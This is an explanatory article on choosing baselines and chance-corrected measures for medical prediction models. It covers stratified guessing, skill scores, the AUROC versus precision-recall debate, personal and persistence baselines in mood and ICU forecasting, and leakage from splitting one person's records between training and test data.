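The stratified guess is a better baseline than a constant answer for macro-F1, a common measure for problems with several possible diagnoses. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores calculated by treating each diagnosis in turn as the positive outcome. A program that always predicts the most common diagnosis gets an F1 of zero for all the others. With the stratified guess, the F1 for each diagnosis equals that diagnosis's share of cases. These shares add up to 1, so the macro-F1 with *K* diagnoses is 1 / *K*.

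In a large test set, no uninformed guess gets a higher macro-F1 than the stratified guess, which predicts each diagnosis at its true frequency. If a diagnosis makes up a share *p* of patients and a program guesses it at random for a share *q* of them, its F1 is the harmonic mean of *p* and *q*. A harmonic mean never exceeds the ordinary average, (*p* + *q*) / 2, and these averages add up to 1 across all diagnoses. The F1 scores therefore add up to at most 1, and they reach 1 only when *q* equals *p* for every diagnosis. With three diagnoses that make up 70%, 20% and 10% of patients, the stratified guess gets a macro-F1 of 0.333, uniform guessing gets 0.285, and always predicting the most common diagnosis gets 0.275.

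This advantage disappears for ordinary F1 with one rare positive outcome. Flagging everyone at the clinic scores 0.039, nearly twice the score of the stratified guess. Scikit-learn recommends the constant strategy for measures like this, which evaluate an outcome other than the most common one.

The word "stratified" in a methods section often has nothing to do with a baseline. Ventura and colleagues used stratified cross-validation, a way of sampling patients. They divided the patients into ten parts with the same share of dialysis cases in each and tested the model on one part at a time. The stratified guess also differs from a within-group baseline, because it uses one set of class frequencies for everyone instead of calculating a separate trivial baseline for each known group, such as each hospital.

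### What an uninformed predictor scores on each measure

| Measure | Uninformed score | At the clinic | The clinic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Average precision | *p* | 0.02 | 0.073 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0 | 0.156 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0 | 0.224 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.0196 | depends on the risks it gives |

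**Average precision** summarizes the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value (precision) against sensitivity (recall) at every threshold. If there are no ties, a researcher calculates it by ranking the patients from highest to lowest risk, noting the precision at each true case (the share of patients down to that point who are ill), and averaging those values. A random ranking of the clinic's patients has a precision of about 2% at any point in the list, so its average precision is about 0.02.

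Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that chance on a precision-recall plot is a flat line at the height of the prevalence. This line is easily confused with the diagonal that marks chance on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) plot, which shows sensitivity against the false positive rate. In Ventura and colleagues' dialysis data, chance precision is 9.5%, and with a threshold of 10% their model reached a precision of 40% while finding 84% of the dialysis patients. Yet they describe its curve as close to random because it approaches the diagonal.

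**Cohen's kappa** measures how much of the possible improvement over chance accuracy a model achieves. Chance accuracy is the accuracy expected from flagging the same share of patients at random. The clinic's model flags 11%, so chance accuracy is 0.02 × 0.11 + 0.98 × 0.89, or 87.44%, and kappa is (0.894 − 0.8744) / (1 − 0.8744) = 0.156. If a model flags exactly 2%, matching the class frequency, chance accuracy is the expected accuracy of the stratified guess.

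**The Matthews correlation** is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the model's yes-or-no answers and the true outcomes. With TP and TN for true positives and negatives, and FP and FN for false ones, it is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

When a model guesses at random, the two products in the numerator are equal on average, so the expected correlation is about zero. When a model always gives the same answer, the formula divides zero by zero, and researchers conventionally set the result to zero.

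**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 for ill and 0 for healthy, so lower is better. If the prevalence is *p* and a program gives everyone the same risk *c*, its Brier score is *p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)². The best constant forecast is therefore the prevalence, which is what the prior strategy predicts, and it scores *p*(1 − *p*). The stratified guess is a much weaker baseline on this measure. It predicts only 0% or 100%, and its expected Brier score is 2*p*(1 − *p*), twice that of the prior strategy.

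In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue for wider use of the Brier score because it evaluates predicted risks across many thresholds. They found that researchers at major machine learning conferences mostly evaluated models at a fixed threshold or on the top-ranked cases.

### The skill score

Since uninformed scores differ so much between measures, a raw score is hard to interpret. A skill score expresses it as a share of the distance from the baseline to perfection:

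skill = (model's score − baseline's score) / (perfect score − baseline's score).

A corrected score of 0 means the model matches the baseline, 1 means it is perfect, and a negative value means it is worse than the baseline. For the Brier score, for which 0 is perfect, the formula becomes 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to the baseline's.

The clinic's model has a skill of (0.894 − 0.98) / (1 − 0.98) = −4.3 on accuracy against the majority-class baseline. On balanced accuracy against chance, its skill is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = +0.5. Both scores use the same predictions, so the signs differ only because the two measures weight mistakes differently.

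Accuracy counts every patient equally. The model makes 1,060 mistakes, 5.3 times as many as the 200 made by the program that flags nobody, so its score relative to that program is 1 − 5.3 = −4.3. Balanced accuracy gives the ill and healthy groups equal weight. There are 49 healthy patients for every ill one, so each ill patient counts 49 times as much as a healthy one. The 120 cases the model finds then count as much as 5,880 healthy patients, far more than its 980 false alarms.

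Accuracy gives a missed case the same weight as a false alarm, and balanced accuracy gives it 49 times the weight at this clinic, only because the condition is rare. Neither weighting comes from a medical judgment. Van Calster and colleagues make the same objection to choosing a threshold by maximizing sensitivity plus specificity, which implicitly takes the prevalence as the right threshold for treatment.

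The choice of baseline can also change the sign of the skill score. The model with 97% accuracy has a skill of −0.5 against the majority class and +0.23 against the stratified guess, so a skill score can't be interpreted unless the paper states the baseline.

With that information, skill scores can show differences that are hard to see in raw scores. Ventura and colleagues also predicted deaths, which occurred in 18% of their patients. The skill scores below are calculated from their published results.

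| Measure | Dialysis: model / baseline | Skill | Death: model / baseline | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (majority class) | 0.910 / 0.905 | 0.05 | 0.900 / 0.820 | 0.44 |
| Macro-F1 (stratified guess) | 0.695 / 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.830 / 0.5 | 0.66 |
| Brier score (prevalence) | 0.066 / 0.086 | 0.23 | 0.072 / 0.148 | 0.51 |
| AUROC (chance) | 0.928 / 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.945 / 0.5 | 0.89 |

The dialysis model has slightly better raw accuracy and Brier scores than the mortality model. But its skill is much lower on both measures, because dialysis was rarer and the baselines were harder to beat.

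The recorded data may not allow any model to reach a skill of 1. Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues (2026), in *The Ceiling Is in the Channel*, estimated the highest balanced accuracy that such data allow. For predicting readmission across 99,343 hospital stays of people with diabetes, the estimate was 0.6225, and their best model reached 0.6223. Its skill against chance is only 0.24, but it could hardly improve without new measurements. The estimated maximums for two diabetes datasets were 0.75 and 0.76.

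These ceilings are uncertain because Chowdhury and colleagues derived them from the predictions of trained models. The estimates would be too low if all the models missed useful information, and the researchers treat the readmission figure as a lower bound. They also repeated the calculation after shuffling the outcomes among patients, which should give 0.5 because shuffled outcomes are unpredictable. The result was 0.5045 in the largest dataset and 0.531 in the smallest, so the estimate can also be too high. Shuffling is a useful check for other models too, since it measures chance performance including any effects of the particular data and testing method.

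### How corrected scores can still mislead

A correction for chance gives uninformed guessing a constant score, but it doesn't necessarily make scores comparable between hospitals. The clinic's model has a kappa of 0.156. In a study where half of the patients were ill, the same sensitivity and specificity would give an accuracy of 75% and a chance accuracy of 50%, so kappa would be 0.50. The Matthews correlation would rise from 0.22 to 0.52. A reader who compared the two studies by either measure might conclude that the second had a much better model.

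AUROC avoids this problem, as long as the ill and healthy patients are similar in both places, but it doesn't show how many alarms will be right. In suicide prediction, for example, most studies had AUROCs of around 0.80 to 0.85, and only some reported measures such as positive predictive value, according to the review *Machine Learning Applications Related to Suicide in Military and Veterans* (2025).

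*Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025) used health records in which 0.92% of the observations involved a suicide attempt. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.85 on such data and its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for cases and one for non-cases. At a threshold that flags 5% of non-cases, it would flag about 43% of cases, but only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. The flagged observations would have eight times the average risk, so the model is informative, but a clinic would need to plan for thirteen false alarms for each correct one.

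The same simulation study also examined whether AUROC becomes unreliable when outcomes are rare. The error in AUROC depended on the number of cases, not their share of the data, and there was almost no bias with 1,000 cases.

Ventura and colleagues argue that AUROC hid the weakness of their dialysis model, which had an AUROC of 0.928 but found only 37% of the patients who needed dialysis. The model ranked patients well, and much of its weakness came from flagging only those with a predicted risk of at least 50%. Lowering the threshold to 20% raised sensitivity from 37% to 70%, while precision fell only from 54% to 45%.

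In the most striking example from Ventura and colleagues, discarding many survivors from the training data cut the mortality model's F1 from 0.721 to 0.345, barely above the 0.305 from flagging every patient. AUROC also showed serious damage, although they call its fall modest. It dropped from 0.945 to 0.809, which means that the share of pairs ranked wrongly, each pairing a patient who died with a survivor, rose from 5.5% to 19.1%.

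### The debate over precision-recall curves

Many researchers recommend average precision over AUROC for rare outcomes. Saito and Rehmsmeier made an influential case for this in 2015. They applied a classifier with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity first to 10 positive and 10 negative cases, then to 5 positive and 15 negative ones. Accuracy stayed at 0.6 while precision fell from 0.6 to 0.33. They argued that people looking at an ROC plot misread specificity and expect too few false alarms, whereas a precision-recall plot directly shows what share of alarms are correct.

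Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that such a fall in precision reflects the mix of patients, not a worse classifier. In one of their simulations, the same point on the ROC curve had a precision of 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. Anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate precision from the sensitivity and specificity shown on the curve. Their simulations kept the score distributions fixed, but in real hospitals a change in prevalence often comes with a change in the kind of patients, which can alter the ROC curve too.

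The most detailed challenge to the usual advice is mathematical. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, wrote both measures in terms of the same quantities. Take the predicted risk of each ill patient as a threshold. Let FPR be the share of healthy patients above it and *F* the share of all patients above it. Averaging over the ill patients gives

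AUROC = 1 − average of FPR,

area under the precision-recall curve = 1 − (1 − *p*) × average of (FPR / *F*).

In a random ranking, FPR and *F* are equal, so the second formula gives *p*, the chance level of average precision. The two measures differ because the second formula divides by *F*. *F* is small near the top of the ranking, so a healthy person ranked above a case there lowers average precision much more than one further down.

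Suppose a model ranks ten patients by risk, and the two who are ill come second and sixth. AUROC is 0.69 and average precision is 0.42. Moving either ill patient up one place raises AUROC to 0.75, but average precision rises to 0.67 if the higher-ranked one moves and only to 0.45 if the lower-ranked one does. McDermott and colleagues proved that this holds generally: correcting any two neighbors in the wrong order raises AUROC by the same amount, while average precision increases more when the correction is nearer the top.

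The choice between average precision and AUROC depends on how doctors will use the model, whatever the prevalence. McDermott and colleagues recommend average precision when false alarms are expensive and only the highest-scoring cases matter, as in choosing molecules for laboratory tests. They recommend AUROC for cancer screening, because doctors would miss the cases with low scores, and for comparing models before anyone has decided how to use them.

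Average precision can also favor some groups of patients over others. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups in which 5% and 1% of people had the outcome, and repeatedly chose the model change that most improved either average precision or AUROC. Choosing by average precision mainly improved the ranking within the 5% group, and in the more realistic version of the experiment it worsened the ranking within the 1% group. Choosing by AUROC improved both. On four real datasets, the effect was mild and the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, but the bias grew with the difference in prevalence. The proof assumes that predicted risks are perfectly accurate in the lower-prevalence group, so the size of the problem in ordinary medical models remains uncertain.

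McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that called average precision better for unbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that didn't make the claim. *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data* (2024) cites their argument as a reason for using AUROC to evaluate models that read eye scans. *VAE-Inf* (2026) still says that AUROC can be misleading because the many negative cases may dominate it. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the fact that AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence.

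Other recent papers report both measures. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) adds average precision because a model with a high AUROC can have low precision among its top-ranked patients. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* uses average precision as a main measure partly because its chance level equals the prevalence, so a score is easy to compare with the prior probability of disease.

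That comparison works within one dataset but not between datasets. Richardson and colleagues tried three corrections to the area under the precision-recall curve: subtracting the chance level, dividing by it, and computing a skill score, which rescales the area to run from chance to perfection. All three corrected values still changed with prevalence, because the effect of prevalence depends on the shape of each model's curve.

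For readers who care most about the top of the ranking, they suggest using the area under only the part of the ROC curve where at most 10% of healthy patients are flagged, rescaled so that chance is 0.5. In their simulations, this partial area distinguished models that the full AUROC could not, and it stayed the same at every prevalence. Van Calster and colleagues, who also defend AUROC, reject partial areas because a fixed limit on specificity can correspond to very different treatment thresholds depending on prevalence and sensitivity.

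Another correction rescales precision and recall before drawing the curve. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for checking how models perform across patient groups, includes a version that Flach and colleagues proposed. This version defines precision gain as (precision − *p*) / ((1 − *p*) × precision), where *p* is the prevalence, and uses the same formula for recall. The clinic's model has a precision gain of 0.83 at a prevalence of 2% and also at 50%, so the correction works for precision, but its recall gain falls from 0.99 at 2% to 0.33 at 50%.

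## Predicting that patients stay as they were

The invented clinic's model makes one prediction per patient. Many other medical models repeatedly predict outcomes for the same person, such as tomorrow's mood, next week's pain or the next blood test. A patient's earlier values are often the best simple guess for such outcomes, but none of the baselines described so far uses them.

Suppose a large group of people rate their mood every day. Their long-run averages have a variance of 4, and each person's daily ratings vary around that person's own average with a variance of 1, so the total variance is 5. A personal baseline, which always predicts a person's own average, explains 4/5, or 80%, of the total variance. But it gives the same prediction for a person's best and worst days, so it misses the changes that mood monitoring is meant to detect.

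A population baseline predicts the same value for everyone, either the average of all ratings or the most common answer. Its root mean squared error (RMSE), a measure of the typical distance between prediction and outcome, is √5 here, or 2.24 points. The personal baseline's RMSE is 1 point. A model with an RMSE of 1.1 would halve the population baseline's error and explain 76% of the variance, but it would still be less accurate than the personal baseline, which assumes that nobody's mood changes.

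The persistence baseline predicts that the next value equals the last recorded one. Whether it does better than the personal baseline, which predicts each person's own average, depends on how long good and bad spells last. Let *r* be the correlation between a person's deviations from that average on successive occasions. The personal baseline's mean squared error is the variance within a person. The persistence baseline's error is the difference between two successive deviations, so its mean squared error is 2(1 − *r*) times that variance. This is twice the personal baseline's mean squared error when successive values are uncorrelated, smaller than it once *r* exceeds 0.5, and a fifth of it when *r* is 0.9.

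### User lift in two phone studies

The 80% in the example is realistic. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, report that personal averages explain over 80% of the variance of some mood measures. They tested what this means for models that estimate mood from phone data, using two public datasets. StudentLife followed 48 students at an American university for a semester, and Friends and Family covered 116 people from another American university and their families. Of these, 15 and 31 people had enough data to be included. Each had at least 30 days with both mood ratings and frequent location readings.

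The researchers used the location readings to calculate daily measures such as how long a person spent at home, how far they moved and how unusual the day's places were for them. They then trained standard models to predict either the day's average rating or whether the day was stressful (or happy). Some models used everyone's data, and others used one person's data to make predictions for that person only.

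These personal models had much lower errors than the population baseline, which would usually count as a success. DeMasi and colleagues instead calculated user lift, the personal baseline's error minus the model's error for each person. A positive lift means the model is more accurate than always predicting the person's usual state. The errors below are the percentage of days predicted wrongly for the yes-or-no questions and RMSEs for the ratings.

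| Dataset and outcome | Personal baseline's error | Personal model's error | Average user lift | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StudentLife, stressed or not | 29.19% | 29.09% | +0.10 | 0.481 |
| Friends and Family, happy or not | 16.51% | 18.67% | −2.17 | 0.967 |
| Friends and Family, stressed or not | 25.17% | 23.35% | +1.82 | 0.240 |
| StudentLife, stress rating | 0.75 | 0.78 | −0.03 | 0.988 |
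| Friends and Family, happiness rating | 0.81 | 0.83 | −0.02 | 0.999 |
| Friends and Family, stress rating | 1.10 | 1.13 | −0.03 | 1.000 |

Each p-value comes from a permutation test and is the chance of an average lift at least as large as the one observed if the model added nothing. None of the six lifts is significantly above zero. Even the largest, 1.82 percentage points, would mean only one more correct prediction about every 55 days.

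The comparison slightly favored the baseline, because DeMasi and colleagues calculated each person's average from all of that person's days, while the models had to predict days left out of their training data. For a person with *n* days, leaving out the day being predicted would multiply the personal average's RMSE by *n* / (*n* − 1), an increase of about 3% at 30 days. That is roughly the size of the three negative lifts for the ratings, so those models were probably about as good as the personal average, but there is no sign that they were better.

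Calculating the lift for each person shows differences that an average can hide. A model that beats the baseline for half of its users and does worse than the baseline for the other half may have an average lift of zero. A large gain for a few erratic people can also make a model look useful for everyone. Most papers that report personal baselines give only the average.

DeMasi and colleagues reviewed studies published since 2010 that used phones or other sensors to predict people's repeated reports of mood or stress. About 77% reported no personal baseline. Roughly half reported a population baseline, so at least about a quarter reported neither. Among the studies with enough detail to compare the model with a personal baseline, some had models that did worse than the baseline. Only one study had tested its improvement statistically across individuals, and its algorithms were no better than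 each person's historical average.

The two phone datasets covered few people for a short time, and neither came from a clinic. DeMasi and colleagues acknowledge that people with mood disorders may vary more from day to day, which would make the personal baseline easier to beat. User lift would still be the right measure for such patients, but the six results can't show how large it would be.

### The last answer as a forecast

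An app that predicts a user's next answer has to calculate its baseline from earlier answers. Allgaier and Pryss (2024) calculated such baselines for seven health-app datasets in *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning*. Users repeatedly filled in questionnaires about tinnitus (ringing in the ears), COVID-19 symptoms, depression, stress or pain, and the task was to predict one answer on the next questionnaire. One baseline was the user's last answer, and another was the user's median or most common answer so far. Two others were the last answer from any user and the average of all users' answers.

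Allgaier and Pryss trained a random forest with default settings in four different ways. In each dataset, they ranked the four forests and the four simple forecasts by F1, minus a penalty for scores that varied across the training data. Predicting the user's last answer had an average rank of 3.29, behind only one forest, at 2.29. That forest's training procedure ignored which answers came from the same user, which made its scores look more stable than they were and so reduced its penalty. A forest that kept each user's answers together ranked 3.57, tied with predicting the user's usual answer. The two forecasts that ignored the user came last, at 6.86 and 7.71.

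In the main comparison, the test users were the most recent 20% to sign up. When Allgaier and Pryss chose test users at random instead, the forest that kept users together moved slightly ahead of repeating the last answer, with an average rank of 3.06 against 3.46 (lower is better). Ranks don't show how far apart the scores were, and a tuned forest or another kind of model might have done better. Still, repeating a user's last answer takes no training, so a forest that only matches it is hard to justify.

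The last answer was the best simple forecast in the four datasets with the shortest typical gaps between questionnaires, from 8 hours to 7 days. The user's usual answer was best in the other three, where the gaps were 7.3 to 14 days. This fits the arithmetic above, since symptoms recorded a few hours apart should be more strongly correlated than symptoms two weeks apart. Seven datasets are too few to show at what gap the usual answer becomes the better baseline, so reporting both is safest.

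*From Detection to Forecasting*, a recent paper by Gala, Sprigler and colleagues, used four weeks of questionnaire scores and phone data to predict the next weekly anxiety and depression category of 121 college students. The best model was 77.7% accurate. About 63% of the reports fell into the mildest of the four categories, so the model clearly beats the population baseline of always predicting that category. But the model's inputs included the students' recent scores, and the results don't show how accurate it would be to repeat last week's category.

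That comparison could well be close. When Gala and colleagues trained models on one student at a time, accuracy was much lower for students whose scores varied more, with a correlation of about −0.89 for the best of these models. Repeating a student's last category would also be less accurate for these students.

### Testing on people who are also in the training data

A model can act as a personal baseline without its developers realizing it. If the training and test data both include records from the same person, the model can learn to recognize that person and repeat the outcome recorded for them in training.

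Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, give the example of a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 meters per second, two people with Parkinson's walk at 0.6 and 0.2, and each person has ten recordings. If the researchers divide the recordings at random, the training data will include other recordings of the slow healthy person, all at 0.4 and labeled healthy. The model can then identify everyone by their speed and reach 100% accuracy. If the researchers keep all of the tested person's recordings out of the training data, the model classifies the slow healthy person as ill and the faster patient as healthy, and accuracy is about 50%.

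The personal baseline would also be 100% accurate in this example, because nobody's diagnosis changes between recordings. The model's user lift under the random division is therefore zero, a sign that its 100% accuracy may come only from recognizing individuals.

Saeb and colleagues found a similar effect in real recordings from 30 people who carried a phone during activities such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. When they divided the data by record, a random forest misidentified about 2% of the activities, even with data from only two people. When they divided the data by person, the error was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with all 30. The gap was also largest for small studies in their simulations, because a model can easily distinguish the participants when there are few of them.

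They also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and 28 of them (45%) had split their data by record. The median error was 5.6% in those papers and 13% in the ones that had split by person. The papers studied different problems, so the split may not explain the whole difference, but the experiment shows that it can have an effect of this size. The tutorial *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation* describes the same choice for electronic health records, where one patient may have many recorded events.

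The paper's two reviewers gave their own views in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al.* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). Little objected that people's data often form distinct clusters, so setting aside a whole person tests the model on a kind of data missing from its training. This can make the model look worse than it is. Splitting by person also doesn't remove other shortcuts. If all the healthy participants are younger than the ill ones, a model can detect age instead of disease and still do well on new people from the same study. Little suggested trying both kinds of split and investigating any large difference.

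Varoquaux argued that a model's intended use should determine how it is tested. A model that diagnoses new patients needs a test on new people, while a model that forecasts a known patient's future needs a test on later records from the same people. Saeb and colleagues agreed, and replied to Little that a random division by record suits neither purpose. In a small study, it would let a model diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. In forecasting, it would let the model learn from records made after the moment it should predict.

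Their answer is convincing for diagnosis. New patients will also be missing from the training data, so if a model fails on unfamiliar kinds of people, the test should reveal it. But Little's warning about age still stands, so a study that splits by person can be misleading.

The intended use also determines the baseline. For a known patient, a model should beat the personal and persistence baselines, which should be calculated only from earlier records. A new patient has no earlier records, so the baseline has to be calculated from other people's data.

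### Copying yesterday's form in intensive care

Persistence can be extremely accurate when the outcome rarely changes. Fracarolli and Riezler (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard to Beat*, studied a surgical intensive care unit in Mannheim, Germany, where a doctor fills in a daily questionnaire about each patient. They derived 45 items from the questionnaire, including whether the doctor suspects an infection, which organs are failing and whether each failure is new. The task was to predict the next day's answers from the current form and 24 hours of other data, such as vital signs and laboratory results.

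The researchers split the data by patient and tested their models on 539 people. Of the 281,952 answers in the test, 10,754 (3.81%) differed from the previous day's. Copying the previous form was therefore 96.19% accurate, although it got none of the changed answers right.

A simple identity shows what a model has to do to beat copying. Let *c* be the share of answers that change, *A* the share of changed answers for which the model predicts the correct new value, and *F* the share of stable answers that the model wrongly changes. The model's accuracy is *cA* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *F*), and the accuracy of copying is 1 − *c*. Subtracting one from the other gives

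model's accuracy − copying's accuracy = *cA* − (1 − *c*)*F*.

In Mannheim, stable answers outnumbered changed ones by 25 to 1, so a model beats copying only if *A* is more than 25 times as large as *F*. A neural network that did not start from copying predicted 20.74% of the changed answers correctly (*A*) and wrongly changed 3.73% of the stable ones (*F*). The difference in accuracy from copying is 0.0381 × 0.2074 − 0.9619 × 0.0373 = −0.028, which matches the network's accuracy of 93.39%, compared with 96.19% for copying. The network predicted about 2,200 changed answers correctly but got about 10,100 answers wrong that copying would have got right.

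| Predictor | Accuracy | Changed answers predicted correctly | Stable answers wrongly changed | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 96.19% | 0% | 0% | 0.8705 |
| Copying plus one rule | 96.32% | 3.49% | 0% | 0.8711 |
| Transition table | 96.34% | 7.23% | 0.13% | 0.8681 |
| Neural network alone | 93.39% | 20.74% | 3.73% | 0.8033 |
| Neural network combined with the rule | 96.09% | 4.43% | 0.27% | 0.8730 |

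The rule in the second row changes an organ failure from "new" to "acute" the next day, because "new" means the failure first appeared within the past 24 hours. It never wrongly changes a stable answer because the researchers had corrected the 27 answers in the dataset that were "new" on two days in a row. The transition table predicts the answer that most often came next in the training data, given the item and its current answer. Neither method uses the patient's vital signs or laboratory results.

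The combined model in the last row has the highest macro-F1, 0.0019 above the rule, but it is less accurate than copying. The gain also depends on when the medical data end. In the main version, the data extended into the 24 hours that the new form describes. When Fracarolli and Riezler cut the data off at the previous form's reference time, the gain shrank to 0.0001, which is indistinguishable from zero.

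They also tried general-purpose forecasting models that other researchers had trained on large datasets. All were less accurate than copying. After further training on the questionnaires, one model, Chronos-Bolt, gave the same answer as copying in all but 2 of the 281,952 cases. A paper that reported only its accuracy of 96.19% could have presented it as an excellent forecaster.

Answers can stay the same even when the patient's condition changes. The doctor sees the previous day's answers while filling in the new form and may leave some of them unchanged. Fracarolli and Riezler can't separate this effect from real stability in their data. Answering "worsened" on two successive days also counts as no change, even though the patient is getting worse.

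The way researchers fill in the data also affects how accurate copying appears. Researchers derived 68.5% of the scored answers from broader answers, so one "no organ dysfunction" became many separate zeros. Among the answers that doctors had entered themselves on both days, 5.96% changed, so copying was 94.04% accurate. Scoring only these answers leaves out about half of all the changes, so it is not simply a harder version of the same test.

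### Baselines for questions and hospitals

Fracarolli and Riezler also tried to rank the answers by how likely they were to change. A score based on the item and its current answer had an AUROC of 0.831, where chance is 0.5. Ranking by item alone, with no information about the patient, already gave 0.786, because some items' answers change far more often than others. The doctor's judgment of how the patient had developed over the past 24 hours changed 30% of the time, compared with 0.1% for whether a digestive problem was chronic.

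The score's average AUROC within a single item was only 0.65. The full score has a skill of 0.66 relative to chance but 0.21 relative to the item-only ranking, so most of its apparent success reflects which question the doctor is answering.

Ranking by item and the personal baseline are both within-group baselines. The first treats each item as a group, and the second treats each patient as a group. Hospitals are another common grouping. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) combined chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were.

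About 91% of the pneumonia X-rays therefore came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the X-rays without pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, and counting ties as half correct, gives an AUROC of about (1 + 0.91 − 0.20) / 2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 on their test data with a program that used only the hospital where each X-ray was taken.

Their neural network had an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined test data. It scored much lower within each hospital system, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, and 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana. A separate network identified which hospital system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, so the pneumonia network could have used the same clues. The combined figure is correct, but 0.805 is the relevant score for a doctor at Mount Sinai, who only has to distinguish between patients there.

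### When a model can beat the patient's own past

A persistence baseline needs an earlier measurement, which isn't always available. *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series* (2026) forecasts a week of laboratory values from the previous two weeks. Its persistence baseline carries the last value forward, but if a patient did not have a test in those two weeks, it predicts that test's average from the training data. For those patients it is a population baseline, so a model's advantage over it may be smaller among patients with recent tests.

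The need for earlier labels matters most for phone apps, because part of their appeal is that people would not have to keep answering questionnaires. If someone stops answering, their last answer becomes steadily less informative. A model that needed only phone data could then be valuable even if it merely matched the personal baseline. This argument doesn't apply to the personal models of DeMasi and colleagues, because each one learned from at least 29 days of its user's own ratings, while a handful of ratings would be enough for a rough personal average.

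Some models do appear to improve on predictions from a patient's past severity. Balliu, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized mood prediction from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, followed 183 students with symptoms of depression for up to 40 weeks. They trained a separate model for each student on the first 70% of the depression scores and on phone data about sleep, movement and social contact, then predicted the remaining 30%. The best version's error was 65.7% lower than that of a baseline without the phone data, but R², the share of variance explained, rose by only 7.1%.

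The baseline was weak. It consisted of a starting level for each student and a trend over the days of the study, and such a trend can drift far from the truth after several weeks. Its median error was about 40%. A single model for all students had a median error of 20% to 23%, even though that model explained less than 5% of the variance. This suggests that the last recorded score or a plain personal average would have been much harder to beat.

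Much of the personal models' advantage over the single model also came from accounting for each student's usual level. When Balliu and colleagues gave the single model a separate starting level for each student, it explained 30% to 46% of the variance, up from under 5%. The fully personal models explained 37% to 66%. The highest figures were for scores the researchers had smoothed over time, which removes some of the short-term changes that are hardest to predict.

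Even so, there was probably more for the phone data to explain in these students than in the healthy volunteers in the earlier studies. Differences between students accounted for only 42% of the variance in depression scores, about half the share in the example at the start of this section. The students whose scores varied most were the hardest to predict, but the phone data also improved their predictions the most. Both findings fit DeMasi and colleagues' expectation that personal baselines would be less dominant among patients with mood disorders.

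Stronger evidence comes from *TwinWeaver* (Makarov, Bordukova and colleagues, 2026), which trained a language model on the records of cancer patients. The model then forecast blood values over the following 13 weeks for 4,999 patients who were not in the training data. The paper reports mean absolute scaled error, which divides a forecast's error by that of a naive forecast, usually one that repeats the previous value. The language model's median was 0.867, compared with 0.966 for the best of the other methods, which included copying the last value forward.

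Most of those other methods had trained on 2,000 patients and the language model on 82,753, but the language model kept its advantage when Makarov and colleagues trained it on the same 2,000. Its lead was slightly larger for the 30 measurements that changed most over time in each type of cancer, where the median errors were 0.830 and 0.947.

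## Age, one vital sign, existing risk scores and well-tuned simple models

A patient who arrives at a hospital for the first time has no earlier answers to copy, but staff can record age, sex and vital signs within minutes. Any one of these can serve as a baseline. For example, a researcher can rank patients from oldest to youngest and calculate the AUROC of that ranking without training anything. If a model with dozens of inputs ranks patients no better than age does, the other inputs haven't improved the ranking.

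### One number against a model

Gupta, Marks and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults*, tested 22 published COVID-19 models against single predictors such as age and oxygen saturation, which a finger clip measures in seconds. *Regional performance variation in external validation of four prediction models*, a later validation study, reports that none of the 22 did better than oxygen saturation alone. It adds that doctors order many laboratory tests for COVID-19 patients because each one predicts severity, and that the results very likely overlap. Such overlap would explain why a model can gain little from most of its inputs even when each is informative. Gupta and colleagues used patients from one site, so some of the models may do better elsewhere.

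The Hypotension Prediction Index is a commercial model for use during surgery that analyzes the arterial pressure wave to predict whether mean arterial pressure will fall below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, a review, cites a meta-analysis that found an AUROC of 0.89 for predictions 5 to 15 minutes ahead. The obvious baseline is the patient's current pressure, which is already on the monitor.

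The index's developers, Hatib and colleagues, reported even higher AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.97 in data from 554 surgical and intensive care patients. *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* explains that they counted pressures below 65 as hypotension and pressures above 75 as its absence, and excluded those in between.

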